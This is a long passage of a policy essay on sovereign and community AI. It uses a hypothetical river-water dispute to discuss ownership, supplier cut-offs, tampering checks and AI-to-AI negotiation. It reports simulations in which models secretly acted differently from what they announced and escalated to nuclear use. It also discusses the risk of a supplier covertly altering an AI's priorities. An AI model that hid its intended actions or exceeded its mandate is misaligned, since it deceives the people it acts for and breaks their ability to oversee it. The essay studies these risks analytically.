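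Tang also reports that assemblies in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 produced different constitutions for AI models. Tang concludes that sovereign AI should mean "nested stewardship", in which Taiwan's 16 Indigenous nations, its Hakka and Hoklo communities and its cities each tune models to their own cultures. Residents of the two cities may well want different things, but two assemblies in the same city would probably also write somewhat different constitutions. Organisers could estimate how much of the difference comes from the cities by holding two assemblies in each and checking whether those from the same city agree more closely than those from different cities.

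### Who settles a quarrel between nested communities

A Hakka resident of Taipei would belong to at least two of these communities, and their stewards may disagree. In the river country, the marsh council's AI might teach pupils that the spawning grounds belong to the marsh people, while the delta villages' AI teaches that everyone owns them. Tang, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, relies on federation, in which AIs follow shared rules for dealing with one another, and on subsidiarity, which sends each problem to the most local level that can solve it. But the marsh council and the delta villages can both claim to be that level, and whoever chooses between them has the real power. Civic AI acknowledges that its framework leaves open who decides what counts as local and who has the authority to escalate a problem.

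A national court could decide, but the state is often a party to the dispute. New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal is a partial solution. It has Māori and non-Māori members and hears claims that the Crown has broken its treaty with Māori. In 1986 the tribunal found that the Crown had failed to protect the Māori language, and parliament made Māori an official language the next year. But most of the tribunal's findings are only recommendations, which the government can decline to follow. A similar panel in the river country would need members from the marsh, the delta and the ministry. It would also need a rule for deadlock, such as having both school AIs teach both claims and say who makes them.

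This wouldn't help a member who disagrees with her own council. Tang argues that no kami could dominate a person's whole life, because people belong to many overlapping communities. That may be true of someone in the capital who has a union, a church and a football club, but a girl from the marshes may have to deal with the council's AI at her school, her clinic and the benefits office.

In *plurality and 6pack care*, an online discussion of Tang's talk, a reader objected that AIs shaped by a community's values would keep its members compliant and block any serious change. Tang replied that a community whose values change can rewrite its AI's policy in plain language, and the AI will respond immediately. This is a good answer for a community whose values have changed, but the girl's community has not changed its values and may never do so. Civic AI treats basic rights as conditions that no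 local decision may trade away, and its federation agreements provide for appeals across boundaries. These protect her only if she can appeal without the council's permission and without relying on the council's AI to pass on her complaint.

### An AI for each person and none for the group

Giving each of the marsh people a personal AI instead of a common one could avoid most of these quarrels. Each AI would translate and argue for its user, and change its position when she did. Nobody would need the authority to define the marsh way, and no council could use an AI to enforce it. Many people might like this, as the participants in the budget experiment did.

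But personal AIs can't supply goods that people can only have together, such as a living language. The philosopher Charles Taylor calls these goods irreducibly social. A perfect AI tutor could let the last speaker of the marsh language keep using it for the rest of her life, but she would have only a machine to speak it with.

Personal AIs might even hasten the loss. Suppose each family asks its AI which language to raise its children in. The national language is worth 4 points to a family whatever its neighbours do. The marsh language is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of families who use it, so it is the better choice when more than 40% do. If some families move away and the share falls to 35%, it is worth only 3.5 points, and every AI correctly advises its family to switch. Each family then gets 4 points, but would have had 10 if they had all kept the marsh language.

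The individualist can reply that the AIs could arrange a pact in which each family promises to use the marsh language if at least 60% of families do the same. The language would then be worth at least 6 points to each family, and the families could agree to the pact without a council. So personal AIs could preserve more than defenders of group rights might expect.

The families would still have to decide which spelling the school teaches, what to do when someone breaks the pact, and who may license the old recordings. Data protection laws won't settle the last question, because they cover personal data, and the Carnegie Endowment observes that a language is a community's asset rather than an individual's. A speaker who sold a company enough recordings of herself would also be selling much of what it needed to imitate her neighbours. These questions need one answer for everybody, so the families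 would soon need another council to decide them.

That council might need an AI only to run the archive, the dictionary and the school's language tutor, which nobody can maintain alone. The AI could leave questions about religion, marriage and contraception to AIs that act for individual members.

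## Whether the group must own and control the AI

The sixth premise of the case is that the group must own the AI, and can, because an AI owned by others would not reliably act for the group. Even an AI that only teaches a language has to run on somebody's machines. If the marsh council rents them from the ministry, the ministry can read what the pupils write and can stop the lessons during a quarrel over fishing rights. The foreign company that supplies the ministry's own AI has the same power over the ministry.

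### Six powers that make up possession

Someone who owns a boat can usually sail it, repaint it, lend it and sink it. With an AI, different people can hold these powers. Six of them matter to the river country's ministry:

- Owning the model means having legal title to it.
- Running it means having it work on the ministry's own machines, so that letters about the river never leave the building.
- Setting its values means deciding which rules and priorities it follows, with no supplier able to overrule them.
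- Inspecting it means reading what it has done and, at a deeper level, examining the model's numbers and the text it learned from.
- Switching it off means being able to stop it at once.
- Keeping it means being able to go on using the same model after the supplier withdraws it, raises the price or goes bankrupt.

How much control a customer can have over a model depends largely on whether it is closed or open. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* explains that a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, runs only on the provider's servers, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A country that downloads Meta's Llama can run, change and keep it, but Meta still owns it and attaches conditions to its use.

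Keeping a model is also far cheaper than running it. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. To run K3 at a useful speed, a computer must hold all those numbers in fast memory, and that takes about as much memory as 22 of this year's most powerful AI laptops have combined. So the ministry could store a copy as a backup and rent machines only if it needed to run the model.

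The AI's letters count as the country's actions if the country has authorised it and can review, correct and stop what it does. The country must be able to set the AI's values, inspect at least its actions, and switch it off, but it doesn't need to own the AI. When the minister hires a foreign law firm, she can instruct the lawyers, read their letters and dismiss them, even though she doesn't own the firm, house them in the ministry or know what they are thinking. However, she will lose them if their government forbids the work. In October 2022 the European Union barred its lawyers from most advisory work for the Russian government and Russian companies. The Russian government carried on because it had its own lawyers.

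The comparison with lawyers is too generous to AI suppliers, though, because lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality by law, while an AI supplier owes mainly what its contract says. Cyprus Mail's *Sovereign AI boom raises questions over provider accountability* (2026) describes a study by the research firm Omdia of 35 companies in 20 countries that sell sovereign AI. Two-thirds of them limited compensation for failures to service credits, so a ministry that bought from one of them would get only a discount on its next bill if the system failed on the last day of the river talks.

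### An agent that somebody else can change

People who insist on ownership argue that an agent is not one's own if another power can alter it or cut it off, but these are different dangers. If a supplier cuts the AI off, the letters stop and everybody notices. The country loses its agent without anyone else gaining one. If the supplier alters the AI, it keeps sending letters in the country's name but follows someone else's priorities. It no longer extends the country's agency, and because its letters look the same as before, the minister may not find out until the reservoir is full.

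On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models kept working.

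In Fortune's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says a US official confirmed this, and calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced). Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

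Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Three days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to a later Fortune report (2026).

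The river country had a month to answer its neighbour. If its ministry had relied on Fable 5 to negotiate that June, it would have lost access to the model for nearly three weeks over a dispute that had nothing to do with water. But a ministry with a second model and a few capable officials could still have answered the letter, since Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models were available. The ministry could not have owned Fable 5 instead, because Anthropic doesn't sell it. A country that refuses to rent such models because it might lose them for a few weeks has no access to them for the rest of the year either.

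Lutnick's remark about alignment supports a better argument for ownership. The dispute was about hacking rather than foreign policy, but a company that needs its government's permission to sell abroad has a reason to accommodate that government on other subjects, and its foreign customers would struggle to tell whether it had.

### What ownership costs

Many countries that want their own AI model start by adapting a foreign one. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, tried to distinguish truly sovereign models from those that are only "nationally branded". Its summary, *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026), describes an assessment of more than 80 countries using 19 variables, which cover how developers built a model, who owns it, how well it handles local languages and what people use it for. Financiarul's *56% dintre modelele AI suverane pornesc de la tehnologii străine*, a Romanian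 press report on the research, says that the firm examined over 170 models in more than 55 countries and found that 56% were adaptations of foreign ones. Llama was the base for 38% of the adaptations, or about 36 of roughly 95 models.

*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts government-backed projects rather than models and finds something similar. About 40% of the model projects it tracks train their models from scratch. The number of such projects has roughly doubled every year because more governments worry that foreign suppliers may cut them off.

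Building an independent AI system is expensive. The consultancy Gartner predicts that a country building a full set of sovereign AI technology will need to spend at least 1% of its GDP on AI infrastructure by 2029, according to IT-Online's *AI platforms lean towards region-specific infrastructure* (2026). If the river country has a GDP of $20 billion, that comes to at least $200 million. Less ambitious projects cost much less. *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) reports that Singapore invested more than $50 million in a model for Southeast Asian languages, and that Taiwan began its own model with about $7.4 million.

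A group that pays for its own model usually gets a weaker one. CNAS finds that every sovereign model trained from scratch is far behind the leading models. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, which is a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. This gap may not matter for translating forms, but it could matter a great deal in a negotiation.

Suppose the rented AI would secure 86% of the dry-season flow for the river country, and a weaker one of its own would secure 83%. If the supplier cuts off the rented AI, the country ends up with the neighbour's original offer of 80%. With p as the chance of a cut-off, the rented AI is expected to bring in

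86(1 − p) + 80p = 86 − 6p

This is more than 83 as long as p is below 50%, so the ministry should rent unless a cut-off is more likely than not. Suppose instead that someone may secretly alter the rented AI so that it accepts 67%. If p is now the chance of alteration, the expected share is 86 − 19p, and renting is better only if p is below about 16%. The figures are invented, and they leave out the value a country might place on the dignity of self-reliance. But they suggest that a government should worry more about someone secretly altering its AI than about being cut off from it, especially when the supplier's home country has an interest in the dam.

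Even a country that trains its own model usually does so on American chips. Nvidia has a 92% share in Counterpoint Research's index of sovereign AI models, according to *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026). Segye Ilbo's *엔비디아, 소버린 AI 점유율 92%…‘국가 AI’ 시장도 장악*, a South Korean report on the same research, puts its nearest rival, AMD, at 4.1%. Marc Einstein, the firm's research director, says that hosting is increasingly sovereign but the supply of chips remains highly concentrated, according to UDN's *Sovereign AI 發展進入新階段 模型競爭延伸至 AI 基礎建設*. CNAS found in April that a national data centre shifts a country's dependence from cloud services to hardware but does not end it, according to ZDNet Korea's *UAE·일본 '소버린 AI' 투자 선두…한국은 7위*.

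Shifting a country's dependence from a rented model to imported chips still does some good. Meinhardt and colleagues note that American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Such controls stop a country from buying more chips, but it can keep using the chips it has. If the country rents a model instead, a ban can cut off its access the same day.

### Managed interdependence and AI agency

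*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that almost no country could control every layer of AI. The layers include minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people, and a few countries or companies dominate many of them. According to the report, even the United States does not lead in physical inputs such as minerals, and the European Union does not lead in computing hardware.

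They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on at each layer and decides where it can realistically act. It spreads its purchases across several suppliers and partners. It uses technical standards and purchasing rules to ensure that its systems work with other companies' products and that it can move its data and programs elsewhere.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, and all four would lose business if countries became self-sufficient. Tanner and colleagues say donations did not influence their findings. Counterpoint's figures also support their point about chips and minerals, so it doesn't rest on their word alone. Their advice to spread purchases across suppliers calls for more caution, because several suppliers can fail together.

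Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing the ministry in a given year. Four of those percentage points come from a possible government order that would hit every supplier in the country, and one comes from problems at the company itself. If the ministry adds a second supplier from the same country, the chance of losing both in a year is still about 4%. If the second supplier is in an unrelated country, the chance is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the strongest rivals of the big American companies are also American. The June order covered only one company's models, so a second American supplier would have been enough that month, but the next order might be broader.

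To be able to switch, the ministry would also need to keep its model constitution, archive, records of past talks and test negotiations in a form that any model could use. It can own all of these for very little money. They probably capture more of how the country acts than the model does, and if the ministry leaves them inside a supplier's product, it will find switching hard.

Anthony argues in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, that countries should seek AI agency rather than AI sovereignty. By agency she means a practical ability to shape what AI does in their societies, which is looser than a group's capacity to act as one. She recommends that countries set priorities according to their main concerns. A country that fears for its language might build a language model before it builds a data centre, and a country whose culture outsiders have often exploited might secure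 its data first. Singapore was mainly worried about the region's languages, so it invested in data and in people who could train models, and was content to use data centres abroad for the training.

She also suggests that smaller countries bargain together and share infrastructure with their neighbours. This is good advice for many, but the river country's most obvious regional partner is the neighbour that wants its water. A shared data centre would put the ministry's negotiating instructions on machines the other side helps to run. The country might do better with a partner on another continent that has nothing to gain from the dam.

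Her version of triage matches the distinction between acting for a group and serving its members. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) similarly suggests that governments may rely on commercial models for routine work and seek more control where the work is critical. The ministry could rent the best available model to translate public notices and use its own model for letters that bind the country.

### Four routes to an AI of one's own

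A group that wants its own AI can train a model from scratch, adapt an open one, instruct a closed foreign one, or buy a product localised by a foreign company. The table compares the powers each route gives the group.

| Power | Train from nothing | Adapt an open model | Instruct a closed model | Buy a localised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the model | Yes | No, but it holds a copy | No | No |
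| Run it on one's own machines | Yes, with enough chips | Yes, with enough chips | No | Sometimes at home, but the supplier keeps the model |
| Set its values | From the training text onwards | By further training of someone else's base | By instructions, within the supplier's rules | By adaptations that the supplier agrees to |
| Inspect it | Everything | The numbers, but often not the training text | Only what it does | Only what it does |
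| Switch it off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though public services may depend on it |
| Keep it | Yes | Yes, but not its successors | No | No |

Switzerland took the first route with Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. They published the model's weights and training code and documented its training data, so outsiders can check what it learned from. CNAS reports that Apertus performs below the leading models, but that it outperformed Llama Scout, one of Meta's open models, after the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. This shows that a home-built model can be good enough for a narrow job, but not that Switzerland had to build one to keep its documents secret, because the canton could also have run an adapted Llama on its own machines.

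Because Apertus is open, the river country could also download it and have a base model whose training it can examine and Switzerland paid for. So countries that have never trained a model can get one of the main advantages of training from scratch, provided that somebody else is willing to train one in public.

Adapting an open model gives the ministry nearly everything it needs to extend the country's agency. It can retrain the model on its own letters, test it, and refuse any update it doesn't like. Much smaller groups can adapt open models too. According to the Atlantic Council, laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of about 120 billion parameters entirely on the device. The marsh council could buy one of these laptops for its language tutor and would then owe the ministry only for electricity.

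The supplier's influence remains in whatever the model learned before the country obtained it. According to the Atlantic Council, the strongest open models since 2025 have come from Chinese companies, and CNAS finds that countries including Egypt, Thailand and Uganda use Alibaba's Qwen in national projects. Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on values when they serve the public in China. A Ugandan ministry can run such a model for years without the Chinese government's permission, but it would have to test whether it wanted to present the model's account of a border dispute as its own.

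An owner of an open model also can't make the developer publish the next one. Meta has released a newer open model, Muse Spark Open, according to UDN's *Counterpoint Research：AI 主權競爭轉型 模型與平台控制成焦點*. But a country that builds its services on one company's free models still depends on that company's business plans. If the releases stop, the country will still have its current model, but that model will become outdated as other countries' models improve.

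A foreign closed model is the cheapest way to get a very capable AI. A ministry that uses one writes its own instructions, pays for what it uses, and can stop at any time. But it has no say over updates, and the supplier's servers hold a record of what it asked. In January a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. The people in those conversations had no part in the lawsuit. A foreign ministry's drafts could identify its country even with the names removed.

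Localised products are meant to correct these weaknesses. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 partnerships under way in June 2026 as part of OpenAI for Countries, which adapts the company's products to local languages and needs and in some cases involves running them in data centres in the partner country. OpenAI says it isn't trying to help countries own their models, and argues that most of them can't achieve real independence. Partners can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. Some provide data instead of money, as Iceland did in a partnership to preserve its language. This may be worthwhile for Icelandic, but the country's language data goes into a model that the country cannot keep.

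The supplier can also withdraw for its own reasons. OpenAI shelved a large infrastructure project in Britain that belonged to the same programme. Cloud companies offer more protection against an order from Washington, though its effectiveness varies. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that the companies thereby implicitly admit they could be subject to such an order. In France, local companies run clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology. For defence and intelligence work, some suppliers offer systems disconnected from their global networks, although critics doubt that all of these are completely isolated.

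Buying AI from a local company doesn't guarantee a government better terms or more information about the product. Omdia found that 28% of the companies it examined disclosed no evidence for their claims of sovereignty, and some expected customers to pay for an audit to verify them. American companies were generally more transparent and offered better contracts than most local ones, with Indian companies as the main exception.

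Countries can combine these routes, but few have the money to do what the United Arab Emirates has done. It developed its own Falcon models and put Falcon H1 into a government app, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. It also has a project based on Qwen and was the first major foreign partner in OpenAI's data centre programme.

The premise that a group must own the AI that acts for it is too strong for most groups. A group needs to be able to set the AI's instructions, read its work, stop it, and carry on if a supplier pulls out. A copy of an open model on a machine the group controls meets these needs quite well. For work that nobody has much reason to tamper with, a good contract and an official who can still write the letters without the AI may be enough.

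### Values without machines

A poor country may be able to control its AI's values while someone else runs the computers. This depends more on who holds the model than on who owns the data center.

If the ministry adapts an open model and runs it on rented computers, the provider can shut it down, but the ministry can take its copy elsewhere. The ministry can also check for tampering by using a fingerprint, a code calculated from the model's file that changes if even one number in the file changes. A dishonest provider could run a different model and report the right fingerprint, so the ministry should occasionally send the same test letters to the rented model and its own copy and compare the answers. With these checks, the ministry seems able to control the AI's values without controlling the machines, although the provider may still be able to read the letters.

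A country that uses a closed model can apply its own values only where the supplier's rules allow. The clearest example is the Pentagon, a customer far more powerful than the river country. It wanted the right to use the AI models it bought "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, after the company refused the terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, as Kahn recounts. Many people will be glad that Anthropic refused, but the episode shows that even the United States government could not set the rules for an AI it rented and could only stop renting it.

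A group can also control the machines without controlling the AI's values, and this is probably more common than the reverse. As Omdia's research director, Camille Mendler, said, "Local hosting is not sovereignty." A country can build a data centre, fill it with its own citizens' data, and use it to run a foreign model whose judgments nobody in the country has examined.

CNAS reports that 80% of the new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026 concerned infrastructure, and only 5% concerned data. Governments like data centres partly because ministers can hold public openings for them. But if the aim is an AI that acts in the group's own manner, these proportions look wrong. A year spent recording how officials hold hearings in the delta would help the river country more with that aim than another data centre would.

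### When sovereignty means control at home

The powers that protect a government from a foreign supplier also give it control over citizens who use its AI. The government can read their questions, change the answers and cut off their access. Tanner and colleagues warn that the language of sovereignty can legitimise surveillance, censorship and political control over digital infrastructure. They add that it could speed up the loss of rights in a country without democratic and transparent norms.

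The conflict is sharpest over where conversations are stored. If a law requires all AI services to keep their records in the river country, American courts can't easily demand them, but the country's own police can. A survivor of the burned villages who asks an AI how to sue the army may be safer if the conversation is stored in another country. The ministry's drafts, however, should stay in the river country. A law could require local storage for the government's records and let private people choose where theirs are kept.

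Tanner and colleagues distinguish policies that build domestic capacity while leaving room for competitors from policies that discriminate against foreign companies. A similar distinction is useful for AI that speaks for a nation. When the government keeps a copy of an open model, trains engineers or pays for recordings of the marsh language, it gives the country a fallback without taking anything away from anyone. A ban on foreign chatbots doesn't provide a fallback, so the government would need a separate reason for it, such as a real security risk.

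Foreign ownership doesn't protect citizens by itself. OpenAI presents its programme for countries as a defence of democratic AI against authoritarian versions, yet it works with the Emirates, which Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classed as "not free". OpenAI argues that working with such governments can help them become more liberal. That may happen, but a company that wants a government's business has a reason to make its model give the answers that government prefers. Citizens would then get an official view of their country from a model that neither they nor their government could inspect.

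The marsh people need the same protection from the ministry that the ministry wants from its supplier. If the ministry's data centre hosts their language tutor, the council should keep its own copy of the model and the recordings on a machine in the marsh school, and somebody there should know how to start it.

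## How such AIs would deal with other groups

The last premise of the case is that a group's AI does not make outsiders worse off. An AI could harm outsiders by cheating or threatening them, but harm is also possible when the AIs on both sides behave well. So far the neighbour's officials have read the river country's letters themselves. Suppose the neighbour gets its own AI, and the two systems negotiate. They could agree on something that people in neither country wanted.

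### Two AIs negotiate over a river

The minister's mandate allows her AI to accept the loss of up to a tenth of the dry-season flow. The AI must ask her before accepting a loss between a tenth and a fifth, and may not accept more than a fifth. The limit is ambiguous, because a tenth of the season's total is not the same as a tenth of each month's flow. If the dry season has six equal months and the fish spawn in two of them, the neighbour could take 30% of the water in both spawning months and none in the other four, and the loss would still be a tenth of the total. An AI that read the limit as a share of the season's total could accept this without asking her, even though the delta would lose its fish.

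Each side also has private information. The neighbour's officials know that their dam would pay for itself if it held back only 7%, so both governments could accept any figure from 7% to 10% without a call to the minister. But if the neighbour learns that she might approve 20%, it has no reason to settle for 10%. Human envoys sometimes reveal such information by accident, and the AI delegates in Liu's tests did too. The neighbour could also try a new way to infer the mandate. If it knows which base model the ministry uses, it can give its own copy hundreds of invented mandates and see which produces letters most like the ones it has received.

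Negotiating AIs can make concessions very quickly. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let programs set the price of a biology book about flies. One program charged 0.998 times its rival's price and the other charged 1.27 times its rival's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The book eventually cost more than $23 million. Neither rule was absurd alone, and nobody had chosen the price. Two AIs could likewise exchange a thousand offers in a morning and trade away an inspection right that no official had thought to protect. Speed could also help the villages. If the AIs finish in a day and the result is only a draft, the ministry has the rest of the month to hold its hearings.

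The greatest danger is in making commitments, because a single remark can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island, and in 1933 an international court held it to his words. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state usually can't escape a treaty because its representative exceeded a specific limit on his authority, unless it had told the other side about the limit beforehand. The drafters had human envoys in mind, but the ministry can take a similar precaution by announcing that nothing its AI accepts is final until the minister signs, while keeping its figures secret.

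Many treaties also need ratification, which often means a vote in parliament. A government can undermine this step by keeping its promises secret. In April 1915 Italy's government promised Britain, France and Russia that it would enter the First World War within a month. It did not tell parliament, where most members had favoured staying out. In May parliament gave the government war powers without having seen the treaty. AI would make such secrecy easier, since a government would need fewer clerks and interpreters who might leak.

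Ratification can also win a country better terms. An envoy who can truthfully say that her parliament would never accept 15% gives the other side a reason to propose a lower figure. If the ministry lets its AI sign on the spot, it loses this advantage, and the villages lose their last chance to object.

### What models advise in foreign policy

There is little public evidence on how AI would handle such talks. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract. They found 12 studies that evaluated AI for statecraft, seven of which used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The true number is somewhat higher, because their list omits a benchmark they cite themselves, and governments may run secret tests. They also criticize existing tests, which tend to score the final deal and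 ignore how the parties reached it, including the order of concessions and how they built trust. They would rather test an AI on limited tasks, such as finding ambiguous clauses in a draft, which might have caught the problem with "a tenth of the flow".

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put different countries into 400 scenarios to make 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country that has rejected a border treaty must either accept the border or rush troops into the disputed area. Only the country changes between versions of the question, for example from China to Germany or Mexico. The seven models tested, all from 2024, often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and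 Britain. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models showed a similar pattern, with France among the countries that got more escalatory advice.

Newer models gave the United States the most restrained advice in a study of nuclear decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, about half of them crises. It varied the countries and some of the wording to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each one five times. In the crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any of the nine nuclear-armed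 states. The two benchmarks cover different models and decisions, so both may be right, but a government could not conclude from either that AI in general favours one country.

An AI can advise two countries differently without being biased. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice to Pakistan may reasonably differ from advice to India. Jensen and colleagues therefore avoid calling the differences bias. They also have no human answers to compare the AI advice with.

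The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official could exploit this by asking repeatedly until he gets the answer he wants. If the harsher course comes up in one answer in five, an official who asks five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting it at least once.

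Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what negotiators do. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed to cooperate on conditions, such as the other side doing the same. An envoy would probably have proposed conditions too, but the main test counted only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate".

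The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This might reflect Japanese attitudes in the training text, or the models might just behave erratically when their language changes. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* calls for more tests across languages and cultural contexts, which would be particularly useful to a country that wants its AI to reason in its own language.

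### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations come closer to a negotiation because each side has to respond to the other. In experiments from 2024, most models escalated conflicts between invented countries. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played rival leaders in 21 games. On each of the 329 turns, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

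The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's actions mostly matched its announcements when little was at stake, but more than half of its more serious moves went beyond what it had announced. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and when the models backed down, they only reduced the violence.

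Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against the other models, but with one it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more severe, while Gemini chose all-out war once. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, the river country's neighbour wants an answer within a month, and a ministry that had tested its AI only in unhurried talks might be surprised by how it behaves.

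At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, whereas the models in the CSIS nuclear benchmark recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers. Part of the gap comes from repetition, because an average game involved about 31 choices. If those choices were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use at each one would lead to nuclear use in about 47% of games. The rest of the gap may come from the different models or from the design. The benchmark required one decision, but the simulation had winners and losers, and a leader in some scenarios was told that the opportunity might not come again.

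A simulation can show that a system is capable of a dangerous mistake and suggest what triggers it, but it can't measure how often a ministry's AI will make that mistake, because the ministry's system has its own instructions and documents, and officials who can stop it. The ministry therefore has to test the system it plans to use. It could replay old disputes with and without deadlines, swap the two countries' names, and have the AI's opponents bluff. If the AI gives up more water whenever the other side is called Russia, the ministry should find out why before letting it send any messages.

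### Fighting in the nation's way

Nobody can call back a missile the way the ministry can sometimes withdraw a bad letter. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that AI may still shape the options those humans see. Some other weapons already operate with less human control. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles on their own.

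Suppose the river country buys an AI air defence system, and a general wants it to fight "in our way". Military historians have long described national ways of war, but neither of the following accounts would help the system decide whether to fire at a particular drone. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1932 that Britain traditionally blockaded its enemies and sent small forces overseas instead of fighting huge land battles. Russell Weigley argued in 1973 that Americans usually sought to destroy the enemy's forces completely. Other historians have disputed both accounts.

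That decision depends on the law of war and the country's rules of engagement. The law forbids every country to target civilians, or to launch attacks that would cause them harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Rules of engagement are a country's own orders about when its military may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. A national way of fighting can affect the decision only where both leave a choice. If the river country customarily fires a warning shot first, the general should write this into the rules of engagement, where soldiers can learn it and inspectors can test for it. If the country has a tradition of answering every attack with twice the force, an AI that learned this from old campaign records might break the law. So the general has good reason to turn the customs he wants to keep into rules, and to prevent the AI from following any others.

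A lieutenant who judges badly can explain herself to a court martial, and she can refuse an unlawful order. A model trained on her predecessors' reports picks up some of their habits but isn't answerable for them. This difference weakens an objection an officer might raise, that rules never cover everything and armies rely on the judgment of people who grew up in their traditions.

Allies make the problem harder. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found several contributing causes, including the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its rules of engagement and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment. The two countries were close allies with broadly similar aims, and a difference in national character did not cause the accident.

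Allies with different rules need to tell one another in advance what each system may do. In Afghanistan, many NATO governments attached caveats to their troops, such as limits on where they could serve, and commanders had to plan around them. AI systems would need similar caveats in a form that other systems can process. The allies would also have to control how shared data is used. If the river country's system may shoot only at drones that have crossed the border, but an ally's may also strike launch sites, the river country's radar could guide an attack that its own rules forbid. Each ally therefore needs an officer who can withhold data or stop a joint operation. Each also needs to keep records that all the allies can examine after a mistake.

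### One AI for everybody

If both countries used the same AI, they would not have to worry about how two rival systems interact. A shared AI could write bluntly to one people and politely to another, and look up each country's customs as needed. It would also be cheaper, which matters to groups like the marsh people. If both countries had inspected the AI, they could trust its measurements of the river more than either ministry's.

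But a common AI could not properly bargain for both governments. A law firm would not normally represent two opponents in the same dispute, because it would know both clients' secrets and could serve one only at the other's expense. The AI could mediate if both governments agreed, but it would then represent neither. Someone would also have to set its defaults. If it misunderstood what "a tenth of the flow" meant, it would repeat the mistake in every river dispute it handled.

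Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues make a more general argument against a common AI. They think many plans for aligning AI assume that reasonable people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They doubt this, and compare society to a patchwork quilt that people keep extending without making it uniform. In their view, people who disagree can live together because they have conventions and impose sanctions on those who break them. They conclude that AI systems should fit the context they are used in, let communities adapt them, keep changing as norms change, and answer to many centres of authority instead of one.

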